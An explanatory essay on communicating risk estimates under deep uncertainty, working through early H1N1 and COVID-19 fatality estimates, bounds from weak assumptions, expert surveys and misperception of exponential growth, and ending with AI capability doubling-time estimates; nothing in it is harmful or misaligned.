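# Communicating risk estimates under deep uncertainty with sparse data

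## What makes a risk estimate deeply uncertain

A risk estimate is a statement of how likely a harm is, how large it would be, or both. Governments, scientists and companies publish such estimates about epidemics, floods, medicines, terrorist attacks and, more recently, artificial intelligence. They often have to publish with few observations, while experts still disagree about what those observations mean. Researchers use the term deep uncertainty for the hardest of these situations, in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the problem, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

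On day ten of a hypothetical outbreak, a health official is an hour away from a press conference where someone will ask how deadly the disease is. Laboratories have confirmed 40 cases, and 2 of those patients have died. One team, using hospital records, estimates that 1 patient in 10 will die, while another, using a household survey, estimates 1 in 500. Cases are doubling about every five days.

Officials were in roughly this position during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009), in *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, pointed out that governments have to act early against a new disease, even though its scale is unknown at first and may increase rapidly. In June 2009, when many countries were deciding on vaccine purchases, the upper estimates of the fatality rate were still close to those for the pandemics of 1957 and 1968,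 according to *Determinants of the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Europe*. Better estimates came only in late August, after the first epidemics in the Southern Hemisphere had ended.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Some of the official's doubt comes from chance. Whether a patient admitted this morning will die is partly a matter of luck, and no amount of study would remove all of that doubt. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty, and it mostly concerns the future. The share of infected people who have died so far, by contrast, has a true value today, but the official doesn't know it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) describes as doubt about things we do not know but could, at least in theory, find out.

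One example is a coin that someone has flipped and covered. Before the flip, the uncertainty came from chance. Now that the coin has landed, it comes entirely from ignorance, but the sensible probability of heads is still one half. Even that figure is a little uncertain. A coin that starts heads-up lands heads about 51% of the time, and a US penny spun on its edge reportedly lands heads only about 20% of the time. The coin may also have two heads if its owner is a trickster, and there is no formula for how far to trust the owner.

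Chance also adds to ignorance, because it can make the fatality rate in a small sample differ widely from the true rate. Suppose the true rate were 1 in 20. Among groups of 40 patients, about one in eight would have no deaths, and about one in seven would have four or more. An official who saw only one of these groups could think the disease much less or much more deadly than it is.

### Known odds, unknown odds and deep uncertainty

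In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique to be grouped this way. A new virus on day ten is close to the second kind. Knight thought the distinction mattered little to a person facing a single decision, who would turn an opinion into a rough probability and treat it like any other.

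Forty years later, the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* gave a reason to doubt that. In one of his examples, there are two urns, each holding 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. You know that one urn holds exactly 50 of each colour, but you know nothing about the mixture in the other. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather draw from the 50–50 urn whichever colour they bet on.

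No set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring the 50–50 urn when betting on red implies that red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same about black. But the two probabilities must add up to one, which is impossible if both are below one half.

Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, but a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman had supporting results. Some respondents, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to the rules of probability. The popular choices violate axioms written by Leonard Savage, yet Savage himself chose the same way and, on reflection, stood by his choices. Ellsberg also tried letting people see a small sample from the unknown urn first, say two red balls and two black. This made them somewhat less reluctant to draw from it, but the pattern remained. People evidently prefer knowing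 that the odds are even to having a few observations that suggest it.

A single problem can also include both known and unknown odds. Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one third, while the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and then prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", choosing the bet with known odds both times.

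Ellsberg called what people were avoiding "ambiguity", which depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the information. He observed that many people facing ambiguity act as though the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimate. Whether they are right to do so is a question about decision rules.

In the urn examples, everybody agrees that a hand drawing a ball produces the result and agrees on what the prize is worth, so only the odds are unknown. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, addressed policy questions where much more is unknown, and told readers to be very sceptical of anyone offering answers about the long-term future. RAND, the American research institute that published their book, defines deep uncertainty in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* to cover disagreement or ignorance about the model,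 the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. For the official, these might be whether people pass on the infection before they feel ill, what share of infected people die, and how many weeks of closed schools are worth one avoided death.

More data would help with the model and the fatality rate, but not with deciding how to weigh schooling against deaths. In 2009, severity was uncertain mostly because data were sparse, and estimates improved within a few months, so it was a milder case than "deep uncertainty" suggests. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under deep uncertainty, advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. This is a reason to be careful about which numbers to give. A count of deaths among confirmed patients is safe enough to report, but a single predicted death toll is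 much less safe if half the experts reject the transmission model behind it.

### Sorting the doubt before speaking

The 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues presents a scheme designed for people who have to communicate uncertainty. They first identify what is uncertain, which may be a fact, such as whether a virus has reached the capital; a number, such as the share of patients who die; or a scientific hypothesis about how the world works, such as whether the virus spreads through the air. They then identify the source of the uncertainty, which may be variation in a sample, poor measurement, limited understanding of the process, or disagreement between experts.

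Their most important distinction is between direct and indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is doubt about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and communicators usually express it as a range or a probability. Indirect uncertainty is doubt about the quality of the underlying evidence, and they usually express it as a list of caveats or a confidence rating. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty, while questions about the forensic expert's competence concern indirect uncertainty.

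A speaker often needs to give both a range and a judgment of the quality of the evidence behind it. The review cites a summary of trials of immunotherapy for cancer patients after surgery or radiotherapy. The best estimate was a 6% lower risk of dying over a given period, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% lower to 6% higher. The summary also gave the evidence a "high quality" rating on GRADE, a four-step scale for medical evidence, so a reader had grounds to take the interval at face value. In the outbreak, a study of 2,000 hospital patients could produce a much narrower range but deserve less trust, if the public wants to know about everyone infected and only the sickest people reach hospital.

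A label that describes the strength of the evidence for a risk can be mistaken for a measure of the risk's size. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because its experts found the evidence of a link to cancer equally convincing for both. Many readers assumed the label also indicated the size of the danger, which it does not.

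Van der Bles and colleagues identified nine ways of expressing direct uncertainty and ordered them from most to least precise. The examples are from their review.

| Form of expression | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Full probability distribution | Curves for how common hepatitis C is in England |
| 2. Summary of a distribution | 601,027 violent deaths in the Iraq war up to June 2006, with a 95% interval of 426,369 to 793,663 |
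| 3. Range, rounded figure or order of magnitude | Between 1,945 and 2,491 tigers in India in 2014 |
| 4. Category with a set meaning | "Likely" in UN climate reports, meaning a 66–100% chance |
| 5. Qualifying words | A dodo "probably" weighed 10.5 to 17.5 kilograms |
| 6. List of possibilities | Either an asteroid or comet impact or massive volcanism explains the Cretaceous extinction |
| 7. Bare admission of uncertainty | A forensic expert told a court that DNA gave support for a claim, but could not say how much |
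| 8. No mention of uncertainty | "1.44 million unemployed people" in a UK statistical bulletin |
| 9. Denial that uncertainty exists | US vice president Dick Cheney in August 2002: "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein has weapons of mass destruction |

The order reflects the level of detail and has little to do with merit. Someone with no grounds for drawing a curve does better to list possibilities. Influenza planners have built this into their procedures. *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* describes a first assessment that grades each measure only as low-to-moderate or moderate-to-high, because early data are too limited for anything finer. For spread within households, the dividing line is 20%.

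### Sparse data, conflicting data and growth

The official has few data, the data conflict, and the number of cases is growing. Each of these problems can occur without the others and needs a different remedy, though people tend to describe all three as "we don't know much yet".

When data are scarce, more observations help, but some kinds help more than others. Calculating a fatality rate requires the number of people who have been ill as well as the number who have died. In New York City in 2009, the count of illnesses was the less reliable number, so health officials ran rapid polls asking residents about flu-like symptoms. *Case Fatality Rates Based on Population Estimates of Influenza-Like Illness* reports that they had a rough number of infections within a week of finishing the first survey. Together with hospital and school data, it suggested a widespread but fairly mild disease, and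 the city shifted its effort from slowing community spread to preventing and treating severe cases. Waiting for more data also helps. *A systematic review of studies on forecasting the dynamics of influenza outbreaks* notes that estimates of severity and spread improved as the 2009 pandemic went on. But with cases doubling every five days, many more people are infected during the wait.

When sources disagree, more data of the same kind won't resolve the conflict. Ellsberg noted that this kind of disagreement can make ambiguity high even when information is plentiful. For example, a different survey from the one behind the Iraq figure in the table estimated 151,000 violent deaths, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. The two ranges do not overlap, so sampling error alone is a poor explanation, and resolving the conflict requires finding out what the two teams did differently. Sometimes estimates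 differ because of counting rules. Most US jurisdictions had stopped reporting mild H1N1 cases by the second week of May 2009, some earlier than others, which would make the same virus look deadlier in one place than in another. *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* dealt with this by using data from New York and Milwaukee, where reporting was relatively stable, although Milwaukee also changed its testing rules partway through.

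When cases are growing, dividing deaths by cases understates the risk of death, because deaths lag behind cases. The official's 2 deaths among 40 cases give a risk of 1 in 20. If a death comes about five days after a confirmed test, and cases double in five days, those 2 deaths belong to the 20 people who had tested positive five days earlier, which gives the hospital team's figure of 1 in 10. Having ten times as many patients would not reduce this error. The remedy is to correct for the delay and state the date of the estimate.

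### What the statement has to do

The review *Risk and uncertainty communication* mainly advises communicators to acknowledge expert guidance, be clear about objectives and work closely with the intended audience. At the press conference, the basic objective is to help people make sensible decisions, such as whether to send a child to school, so the official has to mention any doubt that could change the decision. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) endorses older advice to disclose scientific disagreements and give some indication of confidence, and adds that agencies should describe how the uncertainty might affect the decision.

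Most people will hear the statement second-hand, so it also has to keep its meaning when others quote it. The British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons is the standard example of caveats being lost. The Butler Review, an official inquiry, later concluded that the dossier had omitted or understated the uncertainty expressed in the secret assessments behind it. The government wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy. Other officials drop caveats because they fear losing trust, though the experiments give mixed results on whether caveats reduce trust.

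Someone also has to be able to check the statement afterwards. The Institute of Medicine recommends recording the type and size of the uncertainty partly so that an agency can revisit its decision later. An agency can check a statement like "fewer than 1 in 100 infected people will die" against later data, but "the disease is fairly mild" is so vague that it can hardly turn out wrong.

It is hard to make a risk estimate informative, checkable and easy to repeat all at once. Suppose the official says that between 1 in 500 and 1 in 10 infected people will die, and that confidence in the range is low because the two studies counted different groups. A hospital planner can use that, and a statistician can check it in the autumn, but the headline will be that 1 in 10 could die. Saying that death is "unlikely" is easy to repeat but almost impossible to check. When a researcher asked members of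 a US environmental science advisory board what "likely" meant for a cancer risk, the lowest probabilities they attached to the word spanned four orders of magnitude. "Probably fewer than 1 in 10" would fit in a headline and could still be proved wrong, but it leaves out the household survey, which a parent deciding about school on Monday would want to know about.

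## Working out what a few conflicting observations support

Before the press conference, the official can work out roughly what the numbers support. The official first lists the observations and notes how each person came to be counted, then calculates how far chance alone could have moved each result, and finally widens that range to allow for bias. Bias was a far larger problem than chance in the best-known early estimate of how deadly COVID-19 was. Officials may still overlook it, because the calculation for chance is easy and gives an exact-looking answer.

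The 40 confirmed cases probably leave out many mild ones, because doctors mostly order tests for people with clear symptoms. The hospital records cover only people ill enough to be admitted. The household survey includes mild cases, but some people who reported a fever probably had a different illness.

### What chance alone allows

Suppose that 700 people catch a disease and seven die, roughly the count on one cruise ship in early 2020. The observed rate is 1%, but other true rates could have produced the same seven deaths. If the true rate were 2.1%, one would expect 14 or 15 deaths, and seven or fewer would occur only about one time in 40. If it were 0.4%, one would expect about three deaths, and seven or more would also occur about one time in 40. The range from 0.4% to 2.1% is a 95% confidence interval.

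The interval's relative width depends mostly on the number of deaths. Seven deaths among 70,000 people would give a much lower rate, but the upper limit would still be about twice the observed rate. With 70 deaths among 7,000 people, the interval would narrow to between 0.8% and 1.3%.

The official has only 2 deaths among 40 cases, so the interval for the death rate runs from 0.6% to 17%. This includes the hospital team's 1 in 10 but not the household survey's 1 in 500. If 1 in 500 were the true rate for these patients, a group of 40 would have two or more deaths only about three times in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

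Similar reasoning works when nobody has died. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials with no events, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. If none of the 300 patients in a drug trial has liver failure, a company could truthfully say there was "no evidence" of this harm, but the drug could still cause it in about 1,000 of the next 100,000 people who take it.

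The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises reviewers who find no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A four-week trial can't rule out harm that takes a year to appear.

An upper limit can make a harm look more common than it is if people take it for an estimate. Some side effects come to light only after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to assign these side effects a frequency with the rule of three, and advises against using the rate of spontaneous reports. If the trials were small, a very rare side effect could end up with a stated frequency of 1 in 100.

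### Allowing for who was counted

A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing a sample, but its calculation assumes that the sample is representative. Early in an epidemic it usually isn't, because some cases, often the severe ones, are more likely to be counted than others. This is called ascertainment bias.

If every death is counted, the fatality rate among all infections equals the rate among known cases multiplied by the share of infections that testing detects. A rate of 3.4% among known cases becomes about 0.7% if testing finds one infection in five, and 0.17% if it finds one in 20. Missed deaths raise the estimate. If testing also missed half the deaths, the 0.7% would double to 1.4%.

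The 3.4% comes from the *World Health Organization Opening Statement on COVID-19* (2020) of 3 March, in which the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reported 3,110 deaths among 90,893 known cases. With so many cases, chance alone gives an interval of only about 3.3% to 3.5%. Two weeks later, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis wrote in *A fiasco in the making* (2020) that nobody knew whether testing was missing infections by a factor of three or 300. Correcting for those factors would lower the 3.4% to somewhere between 1.1% and 0.01%.

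Tedros correctly described the 3.4% figure as a share of "reported" cases. But in the next sentence he compared it with seasonal flu, which he said kills far fewer than 1% "of those infected". The two rates have different denominators, and a listener could easily have taken 3.4% as the chance of dying after catching the virus. According to a press report on Hot Air (2020), WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris called the figure "crudely calculated" and expected it to change over time. The figure also left out mild cases that needed no medical care, according to the same report.

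### COVID-19 estimates in March 2020

The cruise ship Diamond Princess, quarantined at Yokohama from 3 February, provided a much better denominator. Health workers ran 3,063 tests among the 3,711 people on board, including tests of many who felt well. By 20 February they had found 619 infections, 318 of them in people who had no symptoms when tested. Tedros had said in the same WHO statement that only 1% of reported cases in China were without symptoms. The ship's figures suggested that ordinary testing was missing many infections.

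Russell, Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the infection and case fatality ratio for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*, used data from the Diamond Princess cruise ship to correct the Chinese figures. They first allowed for patients who had tested positive and might still die, which raised the ship's fatality rate to 1.3% of all infections (interval 0.38% to 3.6%). They estimated 2.6% for people with symptoms.

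The passengers were 58 years old on average, so these rates could not apply directly to a younger population. The team therefore used the reported Chinese death rates for each age group to calculate how many deaths to expect on the ship. The result was about 15 deaths, or 5% of the people with symptoms, which was roughly twice the ship's corrected rate of 2.6%. This suggested that the Chinese rates were about twice as high as they should have been, so the team cut China's reported overall death rate from 2.3% to 1.2%. Since about half of the infections on the ship had no symptoms, the team halved the rate again, to 0.6% of everyone infected.

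Ioannidis started from the same ship and reached a much lower figure for the United States. He took seven deaths among 700 infections, or 1%, and adjusted for the younger US population, which gave 0.125%. Because seven deaths are so few, he allowed for a true rate five times lower or higher. He then added doubt about later deaths and about the passengers' health, and settled on a range of 0.05% to 1%. With a mid-range guess of 0.3%, and assuming that 1% of Americans caught the virus, he calculated about 10,000 deaths. The assumed 1% had no survey behind it, as he acknowledged that nobody had measured how common infection was. (Whether governments should have acted on such thin evidence was a separate dispute.)

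His fivefold margin was wider than chance alone required, since the interval for seven deaths is only about twofold in each direction. But his central figure was too low, because more passengers died after he wrote. *Estimating COVID-19 mortality in Italy early in the COVID-19 pandemic* dates the last death to 18 April and counts 11 deaths among passengers over 70 alone. With 11 deaths instead of seven, his estimate would have been about 0.2% rather than 0.125%.

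Much better evidence came later from antibody surveys, which detect past infections whether or not people felt ill. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) combined more than 2,000 of these surveys with estimates of total deaths, including deaths missing from official counts. For the United States, it puts the fatality rate at 1.28% of infections in April 2020, with an interval from 0.77% to 1.88%, falling to 0.75% by January 2021. The April estimate is about four times Ioannidis's mid-range guess and just above the top of his range.

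Late deaths on the ship explain only a small part of that gap. The passengers' health may explain some of it. On the ship, 11 of the 330 infected people over 70 died, or 3.3%, compared with an estimate of 4.8% for people aged 75 in the 2022 analysis. This is consistent with Russell and colleagues' suspicion that people fit enough for a long cruise might differ from others of their age. Outbreaks in care homes may also have raised the rate in some places.

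Missed mild infections and the strain on Wuhan's hospitals pushed the WHO's figure up. Later deaths among patients already counted, and deaths among people who were never tested, pushed it down. On the ship, the passengers' age pushed the rate up, while late deaths and the passengers' good health pushed it down. Even before anyone could measure the size of these biases, their directions suggested that the WHO's figure was probably too high for infected people in general, and that the ship's count of seven deaths was probably too low.

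The later estimates also show that no single fatality rate applied to every population. For April 2020, the median across countries was 0.47%, and national rates varied more than thirtyfold, mostly because some populations are much older than others. The estimated rate was about 0.002% for a seven-year-old and 20% for a 90-year-old. Even so, the highest national rate in July 2020 was Portugal's 2.1%, well below 3.4%.

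Reviews that summarised the evidence in a single number disagreed partly because they did not account for age. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, found a median of 0.27% across 51 locations, while another 2020 review estimated 0.68%. Neither adjusted for the ages of the people surveyed. A third review estimated 0.23% for a population with the age distribution typical of a low-income country and 1.15% for one typical of a high-income country. Officials who give a fatality rate therefore need to say which population it applies to.

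### Averaging the sources or showing them

Averaging works well when several studies measure the same quantity and differ only by chance. For example, combining two random surveys of the same town, with the same questions in the same week, gives a better estimate than either survey alone. Early fatality estimates did not meet these conditions.

Wilson, Kvalsvig and colleagues (2020), in *Case-Fatality Risk Estimates for COVID-19 Calculated by Using a Lag Time*, made four estimates from data available on 5 March 2020. They left out half of the most recent deaths, divided the remaining deaths by the number of cases known 13 days earlier, and published the results side by side.

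| Population | Fatality rate | 95% interval | Comment by Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.5% | 3.4–3.6% | Perhaps raised by missed mild cases and overloaded hospitals in Wuhan |
| China without Hubei, the province around Wuhan | 0.8% | 0.7–1.0% | Might be the most accurate |
| 82 other countries and areas | 4.2% | 2.6–6.9% | Perhaps raised by undetected spread |
| Diamond Princess | 0.6% | 0.3–1.6% | Fewest missed cases, but older people, and includes infections without symptoms |

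The average of the four rates, 2.3%, lies outside all four intervals and counts most of China twice. Pooling the patients would be no better, because nearly all of them were in China. The result would be about 3.5%, which Wilson and colleagues thought might be the least applicable elsewhere, despite its narrow interval.

Wilson and colleagues still gave an overall judgment that the lower estimates might be closest to the truth. They advised planners to consider a range of 0.25% to 3.0%, with the higher values more suitable where hospitals were poorly equipped or might run out of beds. A planner who disagreed could see which assumption to change.

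### Bounds from assumptions that most people accept

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades on a more formal way of doing this, called partial identification. It starts with assumptions so weak that hardly anyone would dispute them, and calculates every answer consistent with those assumptions and the data. The result is usually a pair of bounds. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds, and readers can see how much precision each assumption adds.

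Suppose the official's 40 confirmed cases come from a district of 10,000 people, where laboratories have tested 200. Suppose also that the tests are always right and that nobody has missed a death. At least 40 people have had the virus. If nothing is known about the 9,800 untested people, all of them could have had it too, so the infection rate could be anything from 0.4% to 98.4%.

But laboratories mainly tested people who were ill or had been near someone ill, so we can reasonably assume that untested people are no more likely to be infected than tested people, 20% of whom were positive. That limits infections to 2,000. With 2 deaths so far, the fatality rate to date is between 2 in 2,000 and 2 in 40, or 0.1% to 5%. The household team's estimate of 1 in 500 is within this range, but the hospital team's 1 in 10 is above it and would be right only if several current patients die.

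Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, did this for Illinois, New York and Italy. They also allowed for inaccurate tests by assuming that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative result were infected. In the imaginary district, the same assumption raises the maximum infection rate from 20% to 52% and changes the bounds on the fatality rate to about 0.04% and 3.6%.

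For Italy on 6 April 2020, they found that between 0.3% and 51% of the population had been infected, and that between 0.1% and 8.6% of infected people had died. Among confirmed cases, 12.5% had died. The bounds were very wide, but they showed that 12.5% was too high for the share of all infected people who had died by then. The 2022 analysis puts Italy's death rate among infected people for that month at 1.7%, well within the bounds.

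Almost all the width of the range came from untested people. Only 1.2% of Italians had taken a test, so more tests of the same kind would have narrowed it very little. Random testing would have narrowed it greatly, because the infection rate among the people tested would then be a good guide to the rate among everyone else. Manski and Molinari also added a conjecture by the US official Anthony Fauci that 25–50% of infections had no symptoms, which raised Italy's minimum infection rate from 0.3% to 0.4% and left the maximum unchanged.

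Manski and Molinari declined to publish narrower bounds because they saw no credible assumption that would justify them. The Institute of Medicine suggests a more familiar approach, in which analysts set bounds by recalculating a result under different scenarios. Manski and Molinari object that analysts often choose several strong assumptions for this, none of them realistic, so the answers may agree closely and all be wrong.

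*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) uses "incredible certitude" to mean reporting exact numbers that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions. In one example, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed US laws, predicted in 2017 that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure, and marking a single point between them if the law requires one. He also describes "dueling certitudes", in which experts publish contradictory exact predictions based on different assumptions. The official's two teams would be doing this if they published 1 in 10 and 1 in 500 without explanation.

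Manski records a reply from a fellow economist, Jerry Hausman, at a 1988 conference: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." The objection has some force. COVID-19 would be not far from seasonal flu at the bottom of the Italian bounds and a catastrophe at the top, so a minister could use them to defend either closing schools or keeping them open.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, answers that decision-makers can combine bounds with a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and so act without pretending that one theory is true. This is a good answer to Hausman, since a made-up point estimate would only hide the assumption it depends on. But decision-makers must still choose a rule, and people also disagree about which one to use.

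How much the width matters depends on the decision. If extra intensive-care beds are worth buying at any fatality rate above 0.05%, Italy's bounds are narrow enough to decide. They are too wide if closing schools is worthwhile only above 1%, because the rate could fall on either side of that threshold. The official could then order random tests, or add a stronger assumption and say so: "The rate so far is between 0.1% and 5%. If we are finding about one infection in five, it is about 1%." The second sentence is open to challenge, but the first would still be true if the second turned out to be wrong.

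### When the observations are opinions

Sometimes there are no relevant events to count. In 2005, H5N1 bird flu was spreading among birds and occasionally killing people, but it did not pass easily from person to person. Nobody knew how often earlier bird viruses had reached that stage and then failed to start a human pandemic, so there was no frequency to calculate. The only way to get a number was to ask people for their judgment.

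Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields at a meeting on pandemic influenza. The epidemiologist Larry Brilliant had organised the meeting to bring together people who understood the threat and people who knew how to keep society running during a pandemic. The researchers asked for the probability that H5N1 would become an efficient human-to-human transmitter in the next three years. They specified that the virus had to pass through at least two generations of human cases, so that anyone could later check whether this had happened.

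Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006) reports a median answer of 15% among the medical experts and 60% among the others. Weighting the two medians by group size gives about 36%, which is not close to either. A newspaper that printed "experts see a one-in-three chance" would have reported more than double the median estimate of the medical experts, who knew most about the virus.

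The medical experts also disagreed among themselves, which their median doesn't show. Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist who helped run the survey, wrote in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that most of their answers were around 10% but a minority were higher. He thought the technology experts had probably noticed how concerned their medical colleagues were and assumed that the probability must be high. But the medical experts had good reason for concern even at 10%, because they expected the virus to kill about 15% of the people it infected. If it did spread efficiently, their median estimates of worldwide deaths were 20 million in the best case and 180 million in the worst.

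The non-medical experts were more pessimistic than the medical experts on other questions, but more optimistic about vaccines. They gave a 15% chance that the United States would have enough vaccine to stop a pandemic, while the medical experts put the chance of adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs below 1%. In a single rating of overall worry, these differences would have partly cancelled out.

Roger Cooke, who works on methods for collecting expert judgments, argues that uncertain experts will typically disagree and that a survey should not try to make them agree. He distinguishes attempts to reach a consensus from a census of opinion, which shows how views are spread across a field. The H5N1 survey was closer to a census, though a small one. People who attend a meeting about pandemic influenza may also worry about it more than their colleagues do, so the official's question about who was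 counted applies to experts as well as patients.

An accurate summary would have given both groups' medians, said which group studied diseases, and mentioned the more worried minority. Fischhoff found no such probability in the extensive news coverage of H5N1. No pandemic followed, which anyone who had said 10% would have considered the most likely outcome. But members of the public who had seen only that experts were alarmed, and guessed that they meant about 70%, had reason to think the experts had exaggerated.

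## Stating an estimate when the quantity is growing fast

A count of infections is always somewhat out of date, because people take time to fall ill, get tested and appear in published figures. This lag matters little when the number of infections is steady, but when infections are doubling every few days, even an accurate count can be many times too low by the time officials announce it.

Suppose the official reports 100 cases, and the average case appears in the figures 12 days after infection. If infections double every three days, they have doubled four times since those 100 people caught the disease, so the total is now about 1,600. In general, you multiply the count by 2 to the power of *L*/*D*, where *L* is the lag and *D* is the doubling time. Chance matters little by comparison, since the 95% interval around a count of 100 runs from about 81 to 122.

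Early in an outbreak, nobody knows the doubling time well. If it is five days, the 100 reported cases imply about 530 infections, and if it is two days, about 6,400. An error in the lag matters less, since with a three-day doubling time, lags of 10 and 14 days give about 1,000 and 2,500 infections.

The doubling time usually comes from the same counts, which can rise for reasons other than faster spread. If laboratories run twice as many tests each week, confirmed cases may climb quickly even though infections are steady. The formula also assumes that the growth rate stayed constant throughout the lag. If schools closed eight days ago and this slowed the spread, 1,600 is too high. The official should therefore present the figure as a conditional projection, meaning what would follow if certain assumptions held.

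### Why people underestimate growth

Experiments suggest that few listeners who hear "100 cases, doubling every three days" would get close to the right answer if left to do this sum themselves. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that stood at 3 in 1970 and rose to 7, 20, 55 and, in 1974, 148. They asked for an intuitive prediction for 1979. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, which would take it to roughly 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants predicted less than half of that.

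According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a simple formula fits such answers well. People do assume constant growth, but they typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent, which is like mistaking a three-day doubling time for one of at least 15 days. Someone who made this error with the official's 100 cases would guess that at most 175 people were now infected, when the right answer was 1,600. As the title indicates, showing people more of the series did not help.

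In the official's example, the 12 days of growth have already happened, so expecting a future slowdown is no reason for participants to guess low. It is still fair to object to treating 22,000 as the only right answer, since no real pollution index could keep multiplying by 2.7 for long. Schonger and Sele (2021) acknowledge in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most growing quantities have a limit, and that an S-shaped curve may describe them better in the long run.

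People also seem unaware of the problem. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* describes an experiment that paid participants for accuracy. They greatly overestimated how good their answers were. A calculator can't help someone who has misunderstood how growth works, because it only fixes mistakes in arithmetic.

Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found the bias in three studies they ran in the United States in late March 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading quickly. Participants tended to picture the virus's growth as a straight line. When the researchers told people about this error and asked them to avoid it, people gave higher estimates of the growth and became more supportive of social distancing.

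An agency can also reduce the bias by describing growth as a doubling time instead of a rate. Schonger and Sele gave one group growth rates and another group doubling times, and the second group's answers were much less biased. Growth of 26% a day is the same as doubling every three days, but working out the effect over 12 days means multiplying by 1.26 twelve times with the growth rate and doubling only four times with the doubling time. Both groups also greatly underestimated the benefit of slowing growth, though doubling times again helped. Over 30 days, cases multiply by about 1,000 if they double every three days, but by only 32 if they double every six.

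Inverting the series also helps. An agency could report the number of healthy people per infected person, which falls as the disease spreads. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors with falling series, but only about a quarter of those who saw these series as numbers gave the correct answer.

Charts are another option. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots by pointing or giving a number. People continued straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. The error was smaller when they saw a smooth curve instead of scattered points. It was also smaller on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so steady exponential growth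 becomes a straight line. But someone who doesn't look at the axis will see a gentle slope even when cases are growing fast, so the official should also write the doubling time on the chart.

### How fast AI models are improving

The same arithmetic applies to measurements of AI models, although their doubling times are in months. Many of the best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate fell as the tasks took people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that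 take a skilled person two hours, though the model may not take two hours itself.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026.

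Some people noticed the change in pace fairly early. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's figures, estimated growth of about ten times a year. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. METR's November estimate did not yet show a slowdown.

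| Estimate of the doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 185 days (Greenblatt, for 2024) | 3.9 times | 15 times |
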